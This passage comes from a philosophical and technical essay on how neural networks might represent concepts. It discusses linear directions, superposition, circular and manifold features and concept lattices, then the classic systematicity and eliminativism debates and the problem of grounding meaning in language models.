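Here h(x) is the activation vector, each φ is the direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature in this input. Suppose a layer has two units, the direction for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8), and the direction for "wet" is (−0.8, 0.6). A picture of an obvious dog that is slightly wet might have strengths of 2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "wet". The activations are then 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.8, 1.9). Neither activation alone represents "dog", but a later unit can recover the dog's strength by using the "dog" direction as its weights, which gives 0.6 ×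 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 2. Using the "wet" direction instead gives 0.5. Because the two directions are at right angles, the strength of one feature does not affect the reading of the other.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a good reason to expect networks to use linear codes. A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a linear feature in one step, whereas a feature with a more complicated code would need further layers to decode it. The information in a linear code is therefore usable even by a very limited reader.

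Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether a network's activations for two separate objects add up to its activations for both together. They gave an image-recognition network one picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both. The sum of the activation vectors for the first two pictures was close to the vector for the third. The same held for photographs of a real dog and cat. Adding the pixels of two pictures produces a blurred double exposure. Across ten examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline for the activations but not for the pixels, so the network creates the additive structure.

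Klindt and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that training a network to classify should lead to a linear code. They assume that a set of underlying features generated the data, that the features all matter to the task, that one could recover them from the network's activations, and that training reaches the best possible solution. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, so the argument explains why linear codes are common but doesn't show that every concept must have one.

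Barez and colleagues think the evidence supports only the weak version of the hypothesis, on which some concepts have their own directions. Simple probes can read many properties from activations, and adding a direction to the activations can predictably change what a model does. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere or in another form, so it is safer to call this "a direction for refusal" than "the concept of refusal".

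It is also unclear which directions count as concepts. A space with directions for "cat" and "car" also has a direction halfway between them, and infinitely many others. Elhage and colleagues want to count "cat" as a feature and the halfway direction as only a mixture. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, which directions are concepts in one network depends on what would happen in a different, larger network, so the geometry of the first network's activity is evidently not enough to identify them.

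### Five features in two dimensions

A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues asked whether a small network could nevertheless learn to store more features than that. Their network squeezes a list of feature strengths *x* into a smaller number of activations and then tries to reconstruct the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by W adds up the directions of the features that are present, and multiplying by Wᵀ measures the result along each direction. The bias *b* adds a fixed number to each measurement, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

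The network had two dimensions for five features, and it stored more of them when they occurred less often. When the features were common, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

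In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose the five features, in order around the pentagon, are a dog, a violin, rain, a crab and bread. If the picture shows only a dog, the reading along each direction is the cosine of its angle from the dog direction. That gives 1 for the dog, 0.31 for the violin and bread, and −0.81 for rain and the crab. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings for the violin and bread.

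| What the picture shows | Dog | Violin | Rain | Crab | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, before bias and ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dog | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and violin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and rain | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias also lowers the dog's reading to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate with longer arrows. In this example, making the arrows about 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.45 would restore the dog's reading to 1 and keep the others at zero.

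The error in the last row is more serious. The dog and rain arrows are 144 degrees apart, so they largely cancel, and their sum points exactly along the violin direction. The network detects neither the dog nor the rain, and instead detects a faint violin that isn't in the picture. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error interference, and sometimes noise, but it isn't random, since the same picture will produce the same false violin every time.

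No adjustment of the weights and bias that read these two activations could fix the mistake. The point for "dog and rain" lies on a straight line between the points for an empty picture and a violin, neither of which includes a dog. A unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot respond to a point between two others without also responding to at least one of them. If features are always fully present or absent, a more powerful reader could distinguish "dog and rain" from a violin because its arrow is shorter. If features come in degrees, no reader could distinguish them, because a violin at strength 0.62 produces exactly the same activations as "dog and rain".

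Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. If each of the five occurs independently in 5 per cent of pictures, two or more occur together in only about 2 per cent. If each occurs in half of all pictures, that figure rises to 81 per cent, and the network would do better to store only two features without interference.

Hinton and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in 1986. They showed that units can locate a single feature more accurately when each responds to a broader, overlapping zone of possible features. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius of the zones multiplies the accuracy by 32. The method fails when many features fall in the same zones.

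The arrangement of the arrows also matters. The dog and the violin are neighbours in the pentagon, and the network reads both correctly when they occur together. In the experiments, features that often occurred together tended to be at right angles or, if there was no room for that, side by side. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where they could cause no errors.

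Features interfere with each other much less in larger spaces. Two random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03, positive or negative, so one feature barely affects the reading of another. But the effects accumulate, and with 100 random features active at full strength, the total interference on a reading is typically about 0.32, roughly as much as one neighbour causes in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they found, especially the neat geometry, carries over to real networks.

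If it does carry over, the claim that a concept is a direction still holds, with a qualification. The concept of a dog has its own direction, which stays the same across inputs, even though no unit is reserved for it. But superposition makes it uncertain whether a concept is active for a given input. The activations may point towards "violin" because the input contains a violin or because it contains a dog in the rain.

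### Days on a circle

Some concepts fit a circle better than a straight line. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the farthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week on a circle and the months of the year on another. If the days are evenly spaced, each is about 51 degrees from the next, so "three days later" is a turn of about 154 degrees, which takes Monday to Thursday and Friday to Monday. The study also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for this kind of arithmetic.

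A circle needs two dimensions, and neither has a meaning by itself, but each day may still have its own direction. Along Monday's direction, Monday has a value of 1 and its neighbours have values of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 would pick out Monday alone. The layout is much like the pentagon, with seven corners instead of five.

The two arrangements differ in whether the overlap carries useful information. In the pentagon, the violin and the crab could swap places without making the code any worse, provided all five features are equally common and independent. Swapping Tuesday and Friday on the circle of weekdays would ruin the arithmetic. The closeness of Monday and Tuesday is interference if they are separate features, but useful information if they are parts of one feature, the week. In that case, the feature is the whole circle, and Monday is a point on it.

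Elhage and colleagues anticipated a defence of the view that concepts are straight directions. Whether a code is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and one can redescribe many non-linear codes as linear codes for more exotic features. For the days of the week, which lie on a circle, these features could be the circle's two coordinates. This defence keeps the claim that features are directions, but it treats two quantities that no one would call concepts as basic, while the concept people were looking for is a relation between them.

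*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) also disputes the circle itself. Its tests include 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." These prompts are useful for studying activations between the seven points. The average of the arrows for Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday but is only 0.62 times as long. If only the angle matters, the model will confuse "Monday or Wednesday" with "Tuesday". If distance from the centre also matters, the shorter arrow could mean that the day is uncertain. Finding seven points in a ring therefore does not establish that the model uses the ring.

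### Curved surfaces

A circle is a simple example of a manifold, a shape that looks flat up close but may curve overall, like the surface of the Earth. Otsuka uses height and weight to explain why concepts might take this form. If weight depends closely on height, points representing people's heights and weights will lie along a curve instead of filling the plane. If the curve bends back towards itself, two people may be close together on the plot but far apart along the curve, with no possible people in the gap between them. Straight-line distance would then be a poor measure of how similar they are.

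Otsuka connects the manifold view with the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze, who objected to treating a concept as just a list of features. An animal's features constrain one another, since the way it breathes has to suit the way it moves. On the manifold view, a concept is the rule that governs which combinations of features are possible, and the shape of the manifold expresses that rule. This also excludes some gerrymandered categories, such as philosophers' standard example "grue", which covers green things observed before a certain date and blue things observed afterwards. A region could contain all of these things, but no rule would govern how they vary within it.

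Noise helps some networks acquire such shapes. A variational autoencoder compresses a picture into a point, adds a little random noise to the point, and then reconstructs the picture. Because the network must still produce a good picture, neighbouring points have to stand for similar pictures. Otsuka describes a network of this kind, trained on faces, in which moving smoothly from one point to another turns a face with glasses into a face without them. Adding noise in this way is stochastic encoding in the strict sense, and it helps to join separate examples into a continuous whole.

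If a concept is a manifold, it is larger and harder to find than a direction. A single activation is one instance, such as a particular face, and the concept is the whole range of possible instances. A researcher who looks only for directions might find several that each match a small part of the manifold and mistake them for separate concepts.

The move from directions to shapes also makes the view harder to refute, because one can always draw some curved surface through a set of points. A circle passes Dennett's test for real patterns if a few numbers describing it predict where most of the days or months are, while a surface that needs a new bend for every example fails. Barez and colleagues allow a feature to be any geometric structure, but its activation must both predict the concept and affect the model's behaviour. They also report a more radical suggestion, that features may not always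 be explicitly represented and may instead emerge from the way a network's parts interact, in which case there might be no shape to find.

### Lattices of concepts

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that a concept is a region with several straight boundaries. Each attribute, such as having feathers or laying eggs, has a direction and a threshold, which together define a boundary that divides the space in two. The concept of a bird is the region on the correct side of every boundary that defines birds. Adding "can hunt" makes the region smaller, so the region for eagles lies inside the one for birds. This explains how the concept of an eagle falls under the concept of a bird, which neither a direction nor a circle can explain.

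The proposal draws on formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept as a set of objects together with a set of attributes. The attributes are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes. These concepts form a lattice, in which any two have a most general concept below both (their meet) and a most specific concept above both (their join). Sharp thresholds would exclude flightless birds from the concept of a bird if flying were one of its attributes, so Xiong makes membership graded, with a probability that rises smoothly as an object's vector crosses the boundary.

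Xiong tested the idea on three language models, using words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into kinds and subkinds. Another model, GPT-4o, supplied the attributes and judged which objects had them. A single direction and threshold per attribute recovered these judgements with F1 scores, which combine precision and completeness, of about 70 to 83 per cent. Random directions scored about 45 to 50. Identifying which concepts include others was harder. The best score was 77 per cent, for animals in Llama 3.1 8B. The method scored 57 for plants in Mistral 7B, while a simpler method that used average vectors scored 61.

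These results support the boundaries better than the lattice. The join of "dog" and "wolf" produced sensible terms such as "canine" and "predator". Their meet should contain only things that are both dogs and wolves, but the top results were "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "terrier". Similarly, the meet of "horse" and "zebra" began with "horse", "pony" and "stallion". The scoring rule may partly explain this. For each attribute, it gives the meet the lower of the two concepts' scores, but something that was both a dog and a wolf would need the attributes of both.

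A lattice also changes what the identity claim requires. Attributes now have their own directions, and "bird" is the region where several of them overlap. There are many such regions, since 20 attributes have over a million possible combinations. Requiring the objects and attributes to match removes many of them, but not all the odd ones. Otsuka mentions an old complaint that abstracting from cherries and raw meat yields a concept of red, juicy food. If strawberries share the same attributes, the matching rule would exclude a concept covering only cherries and raw meat, but it would still allow "red, juicy food". The region for birds exists in the same mathematical sense as the region for red, juicy food. It would be an item that the network has only if some later part of the network treated the region as a unit, rather than just responding separately to feathers and eggs.

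## Two arguments that a distributed network contains no concepts

Two arguments from around 1990 suggest that a distributed network may have no concepts, if a concept has to be an item that the rest of the network uses as a unit. Both assume that concepts, and the beliefs people build from them, must be discrete items with effects of their own.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argue that human thoughts have such parts, so the mind cannot be a distributed network at the level that matters to psychology. Ramsey, Stich and Garon, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), argue that certain distributed networks have no such items, so if minds are networks of that kind, nobody has beliefs as ordinarily understood. The reasoning in the two papers is compatible despite their opposed conclusions. Ramsey and colleagues expected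 Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome their argument, because anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use it as a reason to reject such networks as models of the mind.

Both arguments concern human minds, and what sort of system the brain is remains an open question. A language model, however, is certainly a network. If the assumption both arguments share is right, either the model contains no concepts or its weights somehow implement a system of discrete symbols.

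### Thoughts with parts that recur

Every English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity. To show that it needs explaining, they imagine someone who learns English by memorising a huge phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Learning vocabulary is like memorising a phrase book, since one can learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". Sentences are different because they share words and ways of combining them.

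Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same three parts arranged differently, but it is a mystery if each thought is a single unstructured state. They expect the same of animals. It would be very odd if a creature could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. They admit this is an empirical bet.

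An older argument for the same conclusion relied on the claim that people can in principle think infinitely many thoughts. Connectionists, who support network models, could reject that claim because nobody ever has more than a finite number. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it relies only on facts about ordinary short sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn defend the language of thought theory. On this theory, complex mental representations have simpler ones as parts, the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement, and mental processes respond to this arrangement. They illustrate it with two machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The first writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A".

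The tape machine can handle any "and" sentence because its rule applies to their common form. In the network, the labels are only for the reader, and nothing inside the node for "A and B" corresponds to A. Such a network could infer A from "A and B" but fail to infer it from "A and B and C", a kind of gap that human reasoning does not have. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that nothing would prevent a network from drawing such inferences only from premises it had acquired on Tuesdays.

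### Why a distributed pattern may still lack parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's two machines use one node per thought, and a connectionist could object that a pattern across thousands of units does have parts. They reply that a representation has parts in their sense only if the parts are themselves representations, as "Mary" is within "John loves Mary". By that standard, a thought could involve ten thousand units and still be as unstructured as a single node.

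Some connectionists gave the units meanings of their own, so that the concept of a cup might be a set of small features, such as having a handle. But the word "cup" does not contain the words "has a handle", even if all cups have handles. Fodor and Pylyshyn see no reason to think that having a handle is part of the representation of a cup just because it is part of a definition of cups.

Sets of features also do not record who does what when thoughts are combined. Suppose the thought that John loves Mary is the set {John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient}. Adding the thought that Bill hates Sally gives a set of six features, but the same set also represents "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, could be introduced to separate the two. But 50 names and 20 verbs can form 50,000 simple sentences, and this method would need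 about as many features, while English needs 70 words. The method also would not explain systematicity, because "John-as-agent" and "John-as-patient" would be separate features that share only the spelling of their labels.

The linear representation hypothesis faces a similar difficulty. If a thought were just the sum of the directions for John, loving and Mary, the thought that John loves Mary would be the same as the thought that Mary loves John, because the order of addition makes no difference. A network that adds directions also needs some way to mark roles.

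Fodor and Pylyshyn also require a part to mean the same thing wherever it occurs. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had proposed that the representation of coffee varies with its context, with only a family resemblance between coffee in a can and coffee on a tree. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" expresses the same relation each time, not merely a similar one. Their reply is effective against a concept whose meaning drifts, but less so against one whose content stays fixed while its vehicle varies, as with Dretske's fuel gauges.

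Their conclusion allows that a symbol system could run on a neural network. An ordinary computer is also a network of simple elements that excite one another, but it manipulates symbols at the level where it processes representations. Connectionists whose networks lack recurring parts therefore cannot explain systematicity, and those whose networks have such parts only show how to build a language of thought. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that many connectionists had already tried to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided the two sides.

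### Whether the parts have to be present

Smolensky built structured representations by combining a pattern for each word with a pattern for its role. One can recover the pattern for "John" from the result, even though it need not appear there as a separate piece. Fodor and McLaughlin, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, denied that this was enough. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), quotes their rule that one expression is a classical part of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", where "tokened" means actually present. They argued that something that is not present cannot affect what happens next.

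Simple arithmetic can test this reason. Let 1 stand for John, 2 for "loves", 3 for Mary and 4 for "hates", and encode a sentence as 2 to the power of its first word, times 3 to the power of its second, times 5 to the power of its third. "John loves Mary" is then 2 × 9 × 125 = 2,250, and "Mary loves John" is 8 × 9 × 5 = 360. Neither number contains a separate token for John. Yet multiplying by 9 turns 2,250 into 20,250, the code for "John hates Mary", and 360 into 3,240, the code for "Mary hates John". The same multiplication changes "loves" to "hates" in any sentence of this form, whoever the people are, without factoring the number.

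So a process can respond to structure even if the parts are not present as separate pieces, because the structure affects the properties of the whole. Aydede regards it as an open question whether a neural network can do this well enough to explain human thought, though he mentions an experiment in which David Chalmers claimed to have trained a network to do so. He finds that Fodor and McLaughlin mostly ask how a process could respond to structure without separate parts, and do not argue that it couldn't.

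Suppose that it can. Van Gelder, in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, holds that such networks have their own style of composition, different from that of classical symbols. Aydede replies that they would still have a language of thought, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition requires only meaningful structure and processes sensitive to it, and how the structure is physically realised is a detail of implementation. This part of the dispute is largely about what to call the result. On either description, a concept could be identifiable and have effects without being a separable piece of the pattern it helps to form, which is all the identity claim needs.

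### Whether symbols explain systematicity

A language of thought does not guarantee systematicity either. A machine's grammar could allow "John" only as the first word of a sentence and "Mary" only as the last. Its representations would have real parts, and its rules would operate on those parts, but it could represent John loving Mary and not Mary loving John. To explain why people aren't like this, we have to assume that their mental grammar treats all names alike. Fodor and Pylyshyn complain that a connectionist who merely stipulates that all networks in nature are systematic has not said what makes them so. The same complaint applies to the extra assumption about grammar, though that assumption is simpler than the connectionist's because a single rule covers every name.

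Hadley says that Fodor and McLaughlin rejected Smolensky's answer using a principle of natural necessity, and he doubts that any connectionist system of the time would have satisfied it. If an artificial network is systematic, that is because of its training, which may fall short of what Fodor and McLaughlin wanted from a theory of the human mind. But if a trained network can handle "Mary loves John", it would be odd to deny it the concept of Mary just because different training would have given a different result.

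Other critics reject the premise that thought is systematic. *Systematicity redux* makes this premise explicit by restating the dilemma as one that applies "given that thought is systematic". *Connectionist Languages of Thought* takes the intermediate position that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the networks offered as counterexamples do not refute their conclusion. On balance, systematicity is good evidence that something recurs from thought to thought, but weaker evidence about what form it takes.

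### The language of thought without the argument from systematicity

*The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023), the best-known recent defence of the language of thought, hardly uses systematicity. It points out that maps also have parts that can be recombined, so recombination alone does not show that a mind uses anything like a language. The paper instead looks for six properties that tend to occur together: discrete parts, roles kept separate from what fills them, predicates applied to subjects, symbols for words such as "not" and "or", automatic inference, and the ability to represent abstract categories without sensory detail.

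The separation of roles from their fillers matters most for networks. When the two are separate, John is represented the same way whether he is the lover or the loved, and the role of lover is represented the same way whoever fills it. A map does not fully separate them, because moving a tree symbol changes both where the map places the tree and how the tree relates to everything else on the map. Having discrete parts does not guarantee the separation either, since a system could have separate parts for "green" and "apple" and still represent green differently when the other part is "pen". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reject combinations like Smolensky's by this standard, because they think such combinations imitate composition without preserving the identity of the original elements.

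They find signs of the six properties in places that seem unlike language, including visual perception, the reasoning of infants and animals, and people's quick intuitive judgements. Lupyan (2023) disagrees about people, arguing in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that discrete parts, independent roles and logical operators each lead to predictions that fit human thinking poorly. If he is right, a network that failed these tests might be no different from a person in that respect.

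Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are also more flexible than Fodor and Pylyshyn were. They say that perhaps none of the six properties is strictly necessary, that one mind may contain several formats, and that some of these may resemble deep neural networks. On this view, a system can be more or less like a language of thought. A network might have an abstract representation of dogs that supports inferences, but mix up which dog bit the other when a sentence mentions two. It would be strange to say that such a network has no concept of a dog.

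### Sixteen propositions in a small network

Ramsey and colleagues begin with folk psychology, the philosophers' term for what ordinary people believe about beliefs. As they describe it, folk psychology holds that beliefs have meanings, have effects, and are discrete enough to be gained or lost one at a time. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues call these three properties together propositional modularity.

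Discrete beliefs can also be active or inactive on a given occasion. Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. When he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which of these beliefs he used.

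To show what a mind without such beliefs might be like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network they call Network A to classify ten simple propositions as true and six as false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight input units specified an animal and the other eight a property. For example, the input for "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

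| Property | Input code | True in training for | False in training for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 00001111 | dogs, cats | |
| Paws | 00110011 | dogs, cats | |
| Fleas | 00111111 | dogs, cats | fish |
| Legs | 00111100 | dogs | fish |
| Scales | 00110000 | fish | dogs |
| Fins | 00001100 | fish | dogs, cats |
| Gills | 00000011 | fish | cats |
| Eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | fish | |

The trained network also gave the right answers to two propositions it had never met, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

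If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, a network of this size has 68 weights, plus a bias on each hidden and output unit. Ramsey and colleagues argue that none of these numbers encodes one particular proposition. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute whenever the network classifies "dogs have fur" as true, and each of them also contributes to its answers about other propositions. In an older kind of model, which stores each fact as its own node with labelled links, one can ask whether the fact about fur contributed to a given answer, but they say this question makes no sense for Network A.

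They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In the older kind of model, one could point to the added fact. Here the two networks' weights differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond systematically to the added proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and countless others could too, but Ramsey and colleagues find nothing that the weights and units of all these networks have in common. They call the class "chaotically disjunctive", meaning that it is only a list of cases. If human memory works like this, "people who believe that dogs have fur" is not a real psychological kind, and beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

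The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ramsey and colleagues do not say that the two networks started from the same random weights. If the starting weights differed, many of the final weights would have differed even with identical training, and the comparison cannot show what adding a proposition does.

The codes also make the task easier than it looks from the list of propositions. Every property that is true of dogs or cats has at least four active units, and every property that is true of fish has at most three. A network could therefore get all 17 propositions and both new ones right with two hidden units. One would respond when the animal is not a fish and the property has four or more active units, and the other when the animal is a fish and the property has three or fewer. Nobody has shown that Network A learned this rule. If it did, it had no separate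 item for "dogs have fur" because the rule made storing that fact separately unnecessary, and the example is weak evidence about networks that have to learn unrelated facts.

### Looking for discreteness elsewhere

Ramsey and colleagues anticipate several replies, one of which is that the network may have a discrete code that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone inspecting the memory would struggle to find it, but a person who knew the system could erase that sentence and no other. They concede that finding such a code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but say their critics must show that one is likely. That was a reasonable demand in 1990, but researchers have since developed methods for splitting a network's weights into parts that do separate jobs, so they can now look for such a code.

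Another reply appeals to activations rather than weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values give the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last longer than activations. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they probably haven't thought about it today, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

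This answer is convincing for stored beliefs, but it does not apply to thoughts that someone is having now. A pattern of activation can be an occurrence of a concept, much as a spoken word is an occurrence of a word that the speaker knows even when silent. What lasts could then be the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which it has even when the pattern is not active.

Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last but deny that they are separate enough to be beliefs. Clouseau's belief about the hotel can affect what he does while his belief about the train does not. In Network A, the same weights produce every response, so they see no way for one disposition to contribute to an answer while another does not. This is their best reply, although it assumes that sharing weights makes dispositions inseparable. One could test that assumption by changing the weights so that the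 network no longer accepts one proposition, then checking whether its other answers stay the same.

Discreteness may also appear in how patterns group together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn written English into speech. The patterns in its hidden units fell into groups, with vowels in one large group and consonants in another, though no single unit stood for vowels. Two networks with quite different weights could group their patterns in the same way. They would then have something in common, and the class of networks with a given concept would be more than a list. However, the grouping has to affect later processing, or it is only a convenient summary for researchers.

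### Whether beliefs need separate storage

The absence of a discrete code would show that there are no beliefs only if ordinary talk about belief requires such a code. Bogdan denies that it does. He sees commonsense psychology as a social practice of using and sharing information about other people, which does not assume any particular design of the mind. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* adds that a science can fail to support an everyday idea without refuting it, just as quantum physics does not mention tables and chairs, yet nobody concludes that they don't exist.

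Dennett's example of the belief that zebras don't wear overcoats supports these critics, because separate storage cannot be part of what people mean by a belief like that. Clouseau's case is harder to dismiss, because people ask which of his beliefs led him to suspect the butler, and they expect an answer.

The philosopher William Lycan goes further. He would keep the word "belief" for whatever inner state carries the relevant information, even if common sense is wrong about most of its properties. Ramsey and colleagues reply that, by that standard, phlogiston also exists and is really oxygen. They admit that there is no agreed rule for deciding whether a new theory shows that something does not exist or only corrects what people thought about it. Stich himself later wrote with Ravenscroft, in *What is folk psychology?* (1994), that the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous in a way that matters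 to the debate. The step from "no separate storage" to "no beliefs" is therefore the weakest in the argument, and the claim about storage could be true even if that step fails.

### From beliefs to concepts

Ramsey and colleagues write about beliefs, but one can make a parallel argument about concepts. In most networks, each weight that helps with dogs also helps with violins and rain. Two networks that both recognise dogs may have no weights in common. If a network answers "it barks", there may be no fact about whether its concept of a dog or its concept of a wolf produced the answer. If a concept must be a discrete item with effects of its own, such a network has no concept of a dog.

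Network A shows that this parallel can fail. In its input code, the seventh and eighth units are on for dogs and off for cats and fish. If the eight weights leading from these two units to the hidden units were set to zero, only the network's answers about dogs could change. So the network has weights reserved for dogs, even if it has none reserved for the proposition that dogs have fur. A network can have separate weights for concepts but not for propositions partly because there are fewer concepts. Here, three animals and seven properties make ten concepts but 21 possible propositions.

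The same network fails Fodor and Pylyshyn's test. Its code for dogs works only in the first eight input units. To judge "Children have dogs", the network would need a second code for dogs in the other eight units, with different weights. The two codes would be separate, like John-as-agent and John-as-patient, so nothing the network had learned about dogs as the subject of a sentence would carry over.

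One can therefore isolate a concept in Network A that does not combine freely with others. But the network's designers supplied its code for dogs, whereas a network that learns from photographs or ordinary text has to form its own codes. Only experiments can show whether one can isolate a single concept in such a network from everything else that the same weights encode, and whether that concept stays the same when it combines with others in a new thought.

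## The view that carrying information is not the same as having meaning

Even if researchers isolated one pattern for dogs in a network and found that it combined freely with other patterns, it might not mean "dog". Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but a tree that fails to grow a ring in a dry year has not made a mistake about its age. Some philosophers think a network could likewise carry all its information about dogs without being capable of making a mistake about them.

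Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes natural information, the kind tree rings carry, from statistical encoding, in which a system compresses the regularities in its data. Neither is enough for representation in Wu's sense, which requires a state that is about something, that can be wrong, and that the system uses in ways that depend on what it is about. A state could have high mutual information with something in its environment and still have none of these features.

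### A horse on a dark night

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument that information cannot settle what a state means, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to neural networks. Suppose a state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and one dark night a horse causes it too. It seems obvious that the system has mistaken the horse for a dog. But the state carries the information that there is either a dog or a horse on a dark night, so perhaps that is what it means, and the system was right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it.

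Measuring the information more carefully makes the problem worse. Suppose the system meets 500 dogs, 490 horses in daylight and 10 horses in the dark, and the state occurs only for the dogs and the horses in the dark. The state then carries about 0.93 bits about whether the animal is a dog, and about 1.00 bits about whether it is either a dog or a horse in the dark. If a state meant whatever it carried the most information about, this one would mean "dog or horse in the dark". Any other apparent mistake could be included in the state's meaning in the same way, so the system would never be wrong.

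A similar difficulty is that a state carrying information about a dog also carries information about the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina or camera sensor. The amounts of information don't determine which of these the state is about. For a language model, the word "dog" is also on the path from the animal to the state, so the state might be about the word rather than about dogs.

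*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) summarises Dretske as answering that a state means what it carried information about at the end of the period in which the system learned to use it. After that period, the state can be wrong. But a horse on a dark night would also have caused the state during the learning period, so the state already depended on the disjunction.

### The octopus and the parrot

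A language model trained only on text has never encountered a dog or a horse. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model cannot learn meaning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) retells the thought experiment they used. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. Its replies about coconuts may seem sensible, but it has no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

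Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. The octopus in their thought experiment has access only to form. They thought it would eventually reveal that it didn't understand, for example if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The thought experiment therefore has to rely on the intuition that even perfect replies would mean nothing to the octopus.

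In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot". They described it as stitching together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities for how words combine, "without any reference to meaning". Their objection was to the lack of reference to meaning and had little to do with chance. Setting a chatbot to pick the most likely token every time would not make it understand any more. Chance also doesn't remove meaning that is already there. A doctor who tosses a coin to choose between "flu" and "influenza" means the same illness either way, and a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain is still talking about rain.

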